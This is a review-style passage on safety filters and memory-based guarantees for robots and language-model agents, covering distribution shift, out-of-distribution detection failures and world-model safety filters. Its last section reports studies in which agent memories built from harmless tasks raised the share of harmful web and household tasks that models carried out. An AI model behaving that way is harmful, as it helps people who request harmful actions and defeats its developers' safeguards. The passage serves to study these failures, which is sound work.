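High-dimensional spaces are mostly empty. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. In high dimensions, an agent that required a very close neighbor would have to ask almost every time, so the algorithm accepts more distant ones. Over a million steps, its threshold distance is about 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.27 in ten.

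These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may do much better in practice, but a cleverer algorithm can't avoid the problem entirely. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) shows that learning action values to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε^(d+2) samples in d dimensions, and that this dependence on ε is the best possible. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) produces controllers with guarantees from samples and a Lipschitz constant, but it also needs so much data that it works only for systems with few state variables.

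### Choices that cannot be undone

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. It doesn't penalize an agent for steering itself into a worse sequence, such as by driving into a corridor it can never leave. It also doesn't account for rewards, so it doesn't show whether the agent gets its work done.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It starts from a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying can't know beforehand which is which, but a mentor who already knows can tell it.

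Regret is the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus what the agent earns. The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both provably approach zero. These results hold without resets and even with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

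The proof builds on the earlier result that an algorithm that learns well when mistakes are harmless can be made to avoid catastrophe by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof then shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor. In a particular world, however, an algorithm can avoid catastrophe and still earn little, as with the robot that never moves.

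Adding dimensions slows learning slightly more here. Average regret after T steps in n dimensions falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions and 4.2 million times as many in ten.

### Reusing stored plans

A robot can look up plans computed beforehand instead of asking a mentor while it runs. Model predictive control uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. It can keep the machine within safety limits, but planning at every step may be too slow.

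Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025), in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, solve many planning problems in advance. For each state xᵢ, they store the best action and the cost Jᵢ of following the best plan from there. In a new state x, the robot takes the action of the entry with the smallest value of

Jᵢ + λ‖x − xᵢ‖.

Suppose entry A is 0.1 away with a cost of 8, and entry B is 0.3 away with a cost of 5. With λ = 10, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so the robot copies B. With λ = 20, A scores 10 and B scores 11, so it copies A. A larger λ puts more weight on similarity.

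Castellano and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, the robot's actual cost never exceeds the lowest score in the memory. Let L_J limit how fast the best cost changes with distance, and let L_f limit how much farther apart two states can move in one step under the same action. With discount factor γ, the condition is

λ ≥ L_J(1 + γL_f)/(1 − γL_f).

The result requires γL_f to be below 1. With γ = 0.9, this excludes any system in which one step can increase the distance between nearby states by more than about 11%. If γL_f = 0.8, λ must be at least nine times L_J. The memory must also contain whole paths, so that it includes the state after each stored action.

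To keep the robot inside its allowed region, the researchers plan with a stricter boundary. By the m/L certificate, if a stored action ends 0.1 m inside the real boundary and L_f is 1.25, the same action is safe from any allowed state within 0.1/1.25 = 0.08 m of the stored one. They prove that the robot never leaves the region if such circles around the stored states cover all of it. Since the scoring rule can choose an entry other than the nearest, a careful designer would also check that the robot is inside the chosen entry's own circle.

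The number of planning problems depends on N, the number of balls of a suitable radius needed to cover the region. With random sampling, about N log N times a factor that grows slowly with the desired confidence is enough. Halving the radius multiplies N by about 2ⁿ, where n is the dimension of the region.

In simulations, including one of an inverted pendulum, looking up actions was 100 to 1,000 times faster than planning at every step and performed only modestly worse. Engineers can add new plans without retraining. To save time, the program compares only the 100 nearest entries, which matches the rule in the proof only if the best-scoring entry is among them. Castellano and colleagues list the need for Lipschitz constants as a limitation and suggest learning them from recorded runs, which is reasonable in a simulator but raises the earlier problem on a real machine.

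Their stored plans cover the full length of the task, which can take a lot of computation. *Data-Driven MPC with Adaptively Sampled Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Pan, Castellano and Mallada, 2026) uses plans that cover only the next N steps, where N is now the planning horizon. These plans can underestimate the true cost because they leave out part of what happens later. The proof corrects for this by dividing the lowest score by a number δ between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

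The method was tested on a simulated rocket landing with six state variables. The target was a cost no more than about 120% above the best possible. With a 15-step horizon, δ was 0.65 and the method needed 531,441 stored trajectories. With 20 steps, δ was 0.89 and it needed 354,537. The larger number is 9⁶, or only nine divisions per variable. The same grid in ten dimensions would have about 3.5 billion cells. In 50 test landings, the extra cost was far below the guaranteed limit, so the method may work with much less data than the proof requires.

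The 2026 proof covers cost but not safety. It assumes the system stays inside the allowed region whatever the controller does, and leaves the boundary for future work.

### Covering energies instead of states

Physical laws can reduce the amount of data a guarantee needs. In 2025 Siegelmann and Mallada introduced chain policies, which store short sequences of actions, each with its own certified radius. The controller divides the current state's distance from each entry by that entry's radius and uses the entry with the smallest result. For example, it would choose an entry 0.3 away with a radius of 0.5, which scores 0.6, over an entry 0.2 away with a radius of 0.1, which scores 2. If every score is above 1, the controller switches to a default action.

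*Symplectic Inductive Bias for Data-Driven Target Reachability in Hamiltonian Systems* (Ouyang, Liu and Mallada, 2026) applies this to systems that conserve energy when left alone, such as a frictionless pendulum. Each stored sequence moves the system's energy closer to the target's. Outside the certified regions, the controller applies no input. Under the paper's assumptions, the system then drifts back into a certified region from almost any starting point. The memory therefore has to cover the range of energies instead of every state. When each energy level forms a single connected pattern of motion, the data requirement no longer grows exponentially with dimension.

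With three demonstrations, the chain policy brought a simulated pendulum to its upright target from all 500 test positions. A neural network trained to imitate the same demonstrations succeeded from 42% of them. A stronger imitation method, Diffusion Policy, reached 98% in a separate comparison, so the chain policy's main advantage is its proof.

The proof shows that the system reaches its target, but not that it avoids obstacles on the way. Waiting is a bad default for a robot rolling toward a ledge, though it works well for a pendulum in empty space. The proof also relies on energy that friction would drain, and Ouyang and colleagues leave systems with friction for future work.

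### What the distance has to guarantee

These proofs all need a distance under which nearby states are similar in the way that matters for the proof. Outcome labels don't satisfy this near a ledge, because they jump from safe to fatal there and no finite L is large enough. The same problem arises with the mentor who brakes at the last moment. A graded margin, such as the length of floor left after braking, avoids the jump.

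The embedding must also keep states with different margins apart. An embedding trained only to predict returns may not separate the plank from the detour. If a safe state and a fatal state share a point, no value of L can account for the difference, however many records the memory holds.

Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent doesn't have to identify which embedding satisfies local generalization, as long as one does, though it still needs a way to measure distances in that embedding. They suggest using a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the tests with altered boxes showed that a detector's score may not track danger. The theorem covers a real detector only if its scores behave like the distance in the proof.

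The proofs also assume that the rules connecting states, actions and outcomes stay within fixed limits. The planning papers use one unchanging model of the machine. Plaut and colleagues let the risks vary from step to step, but the mentor's policy must stay the same and local generalization must hold throughout. If a wet floor halves the ledge robot's braking power, its old certificate around (1.2, 0.8) still covers (1.0, 1.1), where the robot now needs 1.21 m to stop but has only 1.0 m.

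## How similarity fails when conditions change

The wet floor is a case of distribution shift, a term that covers several kinds of change. They affect a memory differently. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by which part of the process that produces experience has changed. They write the probability of a single step as

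p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Any of the five factors can change. The first matters only at the start of an episode, because after that the dynamics determine the state.

| What changes | Example at the ledge | Does the distance to memory grow? | Do the stored outcomes still hold? |
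|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The robot starts in a hall where it has never driven | Yes | Yes |
| Observations | The range sensor reads 0.3 m too far | Not reliably | Yes, but the robot looks up the wrong ones |
| How the policy runs | A cheaper chip rounds gentle braking down to zero | Not reliably | Yes, but for a different action |
| Dynamics | Ice forms on the floor | No | No |
| Rewards | The owner forbids the last 0.6 m before the edge | No | No |

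A familiarity test works well when only the starting states change, because the distance grows while the old outcomes remain true. The other changes can leave the distance unchanged. Two changes can even hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera is also mirrored. It still sees "left" in 70% of its first images, and it can notice the change only by moving and seeing the image shift the wrong way.

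None of the selected robustness studies tested a change in observations or in how the policy runs. In the benchmarks and grid worlds examined, the ranking of methods also depended on which part had changed, so a robot that copes with new halls may still fail on ice.

### What distance leaves out

Let r(s) be the risk of an action in state s under the old conditions and r′(s) its risk under the new ones. The memory holds r(sᵢ) for a stored state sᵢ. Adding and subtracting r′(sᵢ) splits the error of using that record into two parts:

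|r′(s) − r(sᵢ)| ≤ |r′(s) − r′(sᵢ)| + |r′(sᵢ) − r(sᵢ)| ≤ L·d(s, sᵢ) + Δ(sᵢ).

L limits how fast the new risk varies with distance. Δ(sᵢ) is how much the risk has changed at the stored state, a change that distance does not measure.

The stored drive at (0.5, 0.2) ended safely. On a dry floor the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s each second, so it can stop from 0.2 m/s in 0.02 m. Suppose that on ice they slow it by only 0.03 m/s each second. Stopping then takes 0.67 m, but the edge is 0.5 m away. A robot at exactly (0.5, 0.2) is at distance zero from a safe entry, so even the strictest distance threshold accepts its state, although its risk has gone from 0 to 1. Handing over to the fallback would not help, because it uses the same brakes.

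The next table shows the margin (the length of floor left after braking) for the three safe drives in the ledge memory. A negative margin means a fall.

| Stored drive | Dry floor (m) | Wet floor, half the braking (m) | Ice (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.75 | −3.17 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.56 | −9.47 |

Water barely affects the slow drive but cuts the fastest one's margin by more than a third, so Δ can differ a lot between entries. For speeds up to 2 m/s, L also rises from 2.24 on the dry floor to 4.12 on the wet one. The certified radius around (1.2, 0.8) shrinks from 0.39 to 0.56/4.12 ≈ 0.14.

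One could also split the error at s instead of sᵢ. The bound then uses the old L, which the designer may already know, but it also depends on the change in risk at s, a state the robot may never have visited. The version above depends on the change at the stored state sᵢ, where the robot can sometimes return to measure it.

García and Fernández saw this failure in their parking task, where the car collided repeatedly in familiar positions after they tripled the steering error.

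### New dangers with familiar embeddings

A filter can miss even a visible danger if its embedding doesn't represent it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that designers should expect this when the embedding comes from a network trained to classify familiar kinds of images. Such training teaches the network to tell those kinds apart but doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

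Researchers trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect photos of dogs. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck presumably describe a dog as well as they describe a cat.

In larger tests, they used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand categories, and looked for two sources of error. To test whether the embeddings separated familiar from unfamiliar examples at all, they trained a linear classifier on both, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. They treated this classifier's errors as irreducible, which is an estimate because a linear classifier can miss curved boundaries. Even the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an estimated irreducible error of more than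 5% on a difficult collection.

The other source of failure was irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images improved the Mahalanobis test by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a designer would have to know what the new danger looks like before choosing which features to keep.

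Giving the network an extra category for "anything else" has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained one network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of other things. It recognized bottles and cans as other things but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which were closer to keyboards and porcupines.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows a similar failure in a robot safety filter. In a simulated maze, a planner steers a ball past a block that the camera can see. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. In the planner's embedding, the median distance between the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter made the same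 decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

Its overall error rate gave little sign of this. The researchers had calibrated the filter to accept 2% of hazards, and it accepted 1.8% overall but 15% of those that the block caused. If blocks became more common than in the calibration data, the overall rate would rise toward 15%, even though neither the filter nor the block had changed.

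A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced the share of block hazards the filter accepted to 3% and the share of safe actions it refused from 30% to 16%. The filter decided correctly on both scenes in 86% of the pairs. When the researchers grouped similar situations into cells, about 45% of safe cases shared a cell with a hazard under this encoder, compared with about 96% under the planner's embedding. Adding the safety labels to the planner's own training helped little.

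Even with a reasonable embedding, a nearest-neighbor test tends to miss new inputs that resemble old ones. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested one on ImageNet with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. It wrongly accepted 16% of texture photos, which look very different from ImageNet's, 30% of nature photos, which look more like them, and 61% of a collection of photos of places.

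Part of the problem was that some images stored in the memory had extreme embeddings, which were closer to the nature photos than to ordinary familiar images. When Liu and colleagues capped the extreme values, the share of nature photos accepted fell to about 25%. Doing this to a failure memory is risky because it could move the records of rare accidents toward ordinary ones.

### Backgrounds and lighting

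An embedding can also respond mostly to the setting. In an example from *CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a search for photos of a sandpiper, a shorebird, returns a dunlin, a plover and a stint before another sandpiper, because the network has learned to match the habitat. In another search, a photo of a curled-up cat retrieves dogs and a wolf before another cat, because the pose and appearance match.

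Suppose every recorded fall happened at a loading dock with yellow lines on the floor. The embedding of a ledge in a carpeted office may then be far from those of the recorded falls, while the embedding of a safe ramp at the dock is close to them. Yuan and colleagues reduce this kind of error by pushing embeddings away from background patterns and by varying an image's style during training while preserving its shapes. Their method improved image searches for birds, cars and products, but they did not test whether it helps a robot recognize hazards.

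Harmless changes can look distant for the same reason, as the altered boxes and the green towel did to the robot detectors. A designer can train the embedding to ignore such changes, but that makes them harder to detect. Li and colleagues point out that designers usually want a network to give the same answer when the lighting changes, which makes its output a poor signal of that change. Conversely, they found that training a network to be uncertain about unusual images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of objects it had been trained to recognize.

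Glare on a floor may come from a new lamp or from ice. An embedding that ignores glare prevents false alarms about the lamp but discards what may be the only visible sign of the ice. Recordings from a dry building can't show whether the embedding should ignore glare, because glare was harmless in all of them.

### Distances that barely differ

Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, and in spaces with that many dimensions distances can become nearly equal. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives this effect, which mathematicians call distance concentration. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. If there are m independent terms, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance averages about √(mμ). Its standard deviation stays near σ/(2√μ), however many dimensions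 there are. The spread relative to the average is therefore about

σ / (2μ√m),

which approaches zero as m grows.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 distances between random points whose coordinates follow a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25, and none is below 20. The formula gives a similar result. Here μ is 2 and σ is about 2.83, so the average distance is 24.5 and the standard deviation is 1. With a threshold of 22, fewer than 1% of random points would count as neighbors, but raising the threshold by 10% would increase that share to almost 40%.

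Suppose two of the 300 numbers are the ledge robot's position and speed, and the rest are irrelevant. Being 1 m closer to the edge than a stored state adds only about 0.02 to a typical distance, much less than the random spread of 1 in those distances. A little noise can then change which entry is nearest. A few entries, called hubs, can also become the nearest neighbors of many others without being usefully similar to them. If a hub is a safe drive, the filter will apply its label to many situations where it is irrelevant.

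The derivation assumes independent dimensions, and Lopez Fune tested it on artificial data. In real embeddings, many dimensions vary together, which weakens the effect. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) notes that in highly redundant data, concentration shapes the distances without destroying the signal. The test by Liu and colleagues used embeddings with 2,048 dimensions and still rejected 84% of the texture photos.

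A designer can check a particular memory by computing its relative contrast, which is the farthest distance minus the nearest, divided by the nearest. Distances from 21 to 28 give a contrast of 0.33. If the contrast is this low for ordinary queries, small errors in the embedding may determine which entries the robot retrieves.

### Filters that predict instead of looking up

A filter can avoid nearest-neighbor lookups by predicting what will happen next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a world model, a network that turns camera images into embeddings and predicts how those embeddings will change after each action. Researchers call these embeddings latents and the resulting filter a latent safety filter. A classifier gives each embedding z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative once a failure is visible.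 The filter's estimate of safety is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted embedding after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margins along the safest path are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, V is 0.1. If even the safest path reaches −0.2, the robot can no longer avoid the failure.

In simulation, this filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with the robot's unfiltered policy. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed V is only as reliable as the recordings used to train the world model and the classifier.

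Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a latent safety filter overestimates safety outside its training data. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car, with no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will rate the path as safe. A memory would also lack entries for the region, but a lookup might return a large distance to the nearest entry.

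Their fix, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next embedding. It uses their disagreement, excluding the random variation that each one predicts, to measure how unfamiliar each predicted step is. The researchers calibrate a disagreement threshold on held-out runs, and the filter treats any predicted step above it as a failure.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions. The last version measures disagreement without separating out random variation.

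| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with cruder disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty threshold cut failures by a third, though the filter intervened about five times as often. The cruder measure prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

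In a simpler driving test, the result depended heavily on the threshold. With the calibrated value, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognized only 43% of unsafe states. They also tried scoring embeddings by how common they were in the training data. Scoring the predicted embedding alone recognized 56% of unsafe states, because the model's wrong predictions tend to look like familiar situations. Scoring it together with the action recognized 87%. Looking up predicted states in a memory is likely to have the same problem with wrong predictions that look familiar.

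### Predictors that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between predictors can't reveal a change that causes the same error in all of them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a case close to the icy ledge. They trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 runs over normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The UNISafe networks' predictions were as close to each other inside the zone as outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. A car using ACoFi also crashed. That method adjusts its threshold when two safety estimates conflict, but both estimates came from the same outdated model, so they didn't conflict enough.

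Cao and Bansal measure prediction error as ‖z − ẑ‖, where ẑ is the model's prediction and z is what the next camera image gives. Their filter uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction and takes the lowest V within it, so larger errors make the filter more cautious. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the fallback steered the car away in time. Prediction error roughly indicates Δ in the two-part bound.

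The radius is a percentile of past errors, and the percentile changes as the robot moves. With a target of 20% misses and a step size of 0.05, the filter starts at the 80th percentile. An error larger than the radius raises the percentile to the 84th, and an error inside the radius lowers it by one point. A separate upper limit excludes embeddings too far from the prediction.

They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When the arm jerked the tomato out unexpectedly, their filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while the other two filters mostly did not. When the camera images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs did. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but fast enough for this robot.

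The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often failures occur. With the settings used on the real arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 55% of the steps in a 170-step run, and even that limit holds with only 75% probability.

The method also can't detect a change until a prediction is wrong. If the ledge robot brakes from 0.5 m/s, its model predicts a speed of 0.4 m/s a tenth of a second later. On ice, the real speed is 0.497 m/s. The error is obvious, but the robot now needs about 4 m to stop. Testing the brakes in the middle of the room would reveal the same error safely. Prediction errors can also have harmless causes. In the tomato task, one spike in the error came from the tomato bouncing as the arm picked up the dustpan.

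### How a filter changes the data

A filter also changes which states the robot visits, and this can invalidate a calibration. If a designer calibrates a filter on runs without interventions, the data may contain no emergency braking or backing away, although the robot will do both once the filter is active. Cao and Bansal list this among the ways their guarantee can fail. Wibowo and colleagues do not list differences in visited states as a separate kind of shift, because they count them as effects of learning or of some other change.

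In the maze study, the researchers calibrated the filters on random pushes, and the guarantee does not yet cover pushes that a planner chooses. The planner reached 72% of reachable goals with the filter that used a separate safety encoder and 39% with the filter that used the planner's embedding. But 6% of episodes with the separate encoder ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% for the other filter and 37% with no filter.

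An intervention can also leave the robot in a state its ordinary policy has never encountered. In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often flagged the situation as unfamiliar and intervened repeatedly, which stalled the arm. The filter by Cao and Bansal stalled less, but it also left more tasks unfinished when conditions changed, partly because the policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

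When a failure memory blocks an action, the robot stops collecting evidence about that action. If ice causes several falls and then melts, the memory will keep blocking drives that are safe again, and the robot will never make the drives that could show the ice is gone. A familiarity test, by contrast, will keep allowing the old safe drive at (0.5, 0.2) after ice forms, so the robot may discover the ice by falling.

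### Keeping a memory up to date

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a memory for vehicles and robots that people could check and revise. Each entry would record the situation, the action, how others responded, what followed and whether the robot recovered, along with the entry's source, date, assumptions and level of confidence. The system would look for conflicting entries, recheck old ones, and give less weight to outdated ones or delete them. The paper presents a concept without experiments, so there is no evidence yet that these measures prevent accidents.

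Recording the context would help at the ledge if the robot could measure temperature or wheel slip. When the floor was icy, entries from a dry floor would then be farther from the current situation and no longer match it. But designers can record only the conditions they think of and have sensors for. Adding context also leaves fewer entries for each combination of conditions. Four floor conditions and five loads make 20 combinations, each with an average of one twentieth of the entries. Wibowo and colleagues cite earlier learning methods that detect a change of context, including work on learning a separate policy for each context. Those methods address changing conditions in general, while the proposal applies context to records of accidents and near misses. Dates alone can't be used to detect ice, but an engineer who knows when conditions changed can use them to identify the entries from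 before the change.

Entries should store what physically happened as well as a label. If the owner forbids the last 0.6 m before the edge, the "safe" label on the drive at (0.5, 0.2) becomes wrong, but a program can correct it from the recorded positions without another drive. *AnySafe* (2025) offers similar flexibility in a world-model filter. During training, the filter treats many different images as examples of what to avoid, so a user can later specify a new hazard with an image.

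Rechecking an entry measures Δ at that state, but repeating the drive at (0.5, 0.2) on ice would send the robot over the edge. It is safer to measure the braking distance far from the ledge, and a change in braking is easier to detect at higher speeds. Halving the braking power adds only 2 cm to the stopping distance from 0.2 m/s, which a cheap sensor could miss, but 32 cm from 0.8 m/s. Detecting the change by counting accidents would take much longer.

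Park and colleagues ran a related test in crowd simulations, using a memory collected entirely under the new conditions. Collisions with people fell only slightly below the level without any memory, so most of the benefit of the new data came from undoing the harm caused by the old data.

Giving old entries less weight can weaken warnings that are still valid. At (0.4, 0.4), the three nearest entries are two falls and a safe drive, which gives a risk of 2/3. Suppose an entry's weight halves every 30 days, the falls happened 90 days ago and the safe drive happened today. Each fall then has a weight of 1/8, and the estimated risk drops to 0.2, although the ledge hasn't changed. If only safe entries lose weight with age, a 90-day-old safe drive would instead raise the estimate to 0.94. This rule is more cautious, but it will cause more and more false alarms unless the robot keeps collecting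 safe drives.

Agostinelli and colleagues tested a form of forgetting in which clusters fade, but measured only its effect on rewards. Ma and colleagues warn that too much forgetting could make a system repeat its failures. A designer could let records of safe outcomes expire automatically but require a new measurement before deleting the record of a fall.

Of these remedies, monitoring prediction errors has the most direct experimental support, although Cao and Bansal tested it on a world-model filter. A nearest-neighbor memory could do the same kind of monitoring if it stored the state that followed each action. When the robot repeats an action from a nearby state, it can compare the new result with the stored one. A large difference suggests that the dynamics or the sensors have changed, and the filter could reduce the margins of all related entries, including those the robot has not revisited.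 If only the owner's rules have changed, the robot moves exactly as before, so this check won't detect the change and someone has to update the labels.

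## When language-model agents imitate retrieved experience

A language-model agent can use a memory without a fixed rule for combining outcomes. After each task, it stores the request and what it did. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the records with the most similar requests and adds them to its prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. The model's weights stay the same, so everything the agent has learned from these tasks is in the stored text.

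In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how three such agents used their stored records. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records and retrieved four stored records per task. Another planned a car's path and retrieved one. The third identified attacks on internet-connected devices and retrieved three.

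Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each request matched the retrieved one, and how closely the agent's output matched the retrieved output. For the hospital agent, they compared requests by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and compared outputs with a program that detects plagiarized code. For the driving agent, output similarity was exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two paths, so identical paths score 1 and paths at a distance of 1 score 0.37. Both similarities rose together as the memories grew and closer matches became available, a pattern the researchers call "experience following".

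The correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. A performance gap between the original and corrected versions appeared immediately, and it widened over time when the agent stored every task.

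The gap widens because a copied mistake becomes a new record that the agent can copy again. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 10% of tasks by itself, and repeats the mistake 90% of the time when the one record it retrieves is wrong. If it stores everything, its error rate e settles at about 53%, the solution to e = 0.1 + 0.81e. A check that keeps out 80% of the wrong records would hold the rate near 12%.

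The table shows the success rates with different rules for storing records.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Some records resemble many requests but rarely help with them. Questions about a patient's first and last admission, for example, may have nearly the same embedding but need different code. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had been in use for at least five tasks with poor average results. When they checked results against known answers, the deletions raised the hospital agent's success to 42.7% and the network agent's to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the deletions lowered the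 network agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's mistakes led to the removal of useful records.

They also tried deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved, which shrank the hospital memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Like earlier usage-based rules, this one could discard the record of a rare accident. If the agent instead deletes records based on their average results, a misleading record can affect five tasks before the agent removes it.

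### Errors that survive deletion

Many agents also store lessons that they draw from their records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson can return after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one lucky purchase that it needn't check sizes. It follows this rule on ten more tasks and stores a record of each. If an engineer then deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from those ten records.

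Their remedy is to keep the records but write new advice for each task and discard it afterward. Across three models and three sets of simulated tasks, this agent succeeded 59.9% of the time. Agents that retrieved only records succeeded 53.5% of the time, those that retrieved only stored lessons 49.0%, and those that retrieved both 49.3%. When the researchers stored the new advice, success fell in all four settings they tried, including from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

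The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. The researchers flagged lessons whose use coincided with lower success, then checked the lessons the agent later drew from records of tasks where it had used the flagged ones. In most of the six settings, these later lessons were flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, in which case both the original and later lessons could be flagged even if no error passed between them. In a controlled test on 30 tasks, correct lessons raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%, a drop of about one task.

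### Harmless memories and harmful requests

An agent's memory can be unsafe even if its entries are checked for correct answers. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that success on the current task is an unreliable reason to store a lesson, because the lesson may contain an unsafe shortcut or apply too broadly. Even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

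Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. For web tasks, the agents built memories from 812 harmless tasks in WebArena, a collection of working test websites, then received 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART and 657 risky web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For household tasks, they learned from 269 harmless instructions in SafeAgentBench, then received 269 hazardous ones. The agents retrieved three memory items at each step. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they behaved unsafely, before and after they had a memory.

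| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
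| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase on BrowserART amounts to six tasks, which could be chance, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. These memories were fixed before the safety tests. In a second system that added lessons after every task, unsafe behavior rose early and did not return to its starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% after more than 800 harmless tasks.

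Retrieved memories also make the prompt longer, which alone can impair a model. To test this, the researchers removed the memories and expanded the instructions to match the average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o completed 37% of harmful tasks at first, 51% with memories from the second system, and 38% with the expanded instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The increase therefore came mainly from what the memories contained.

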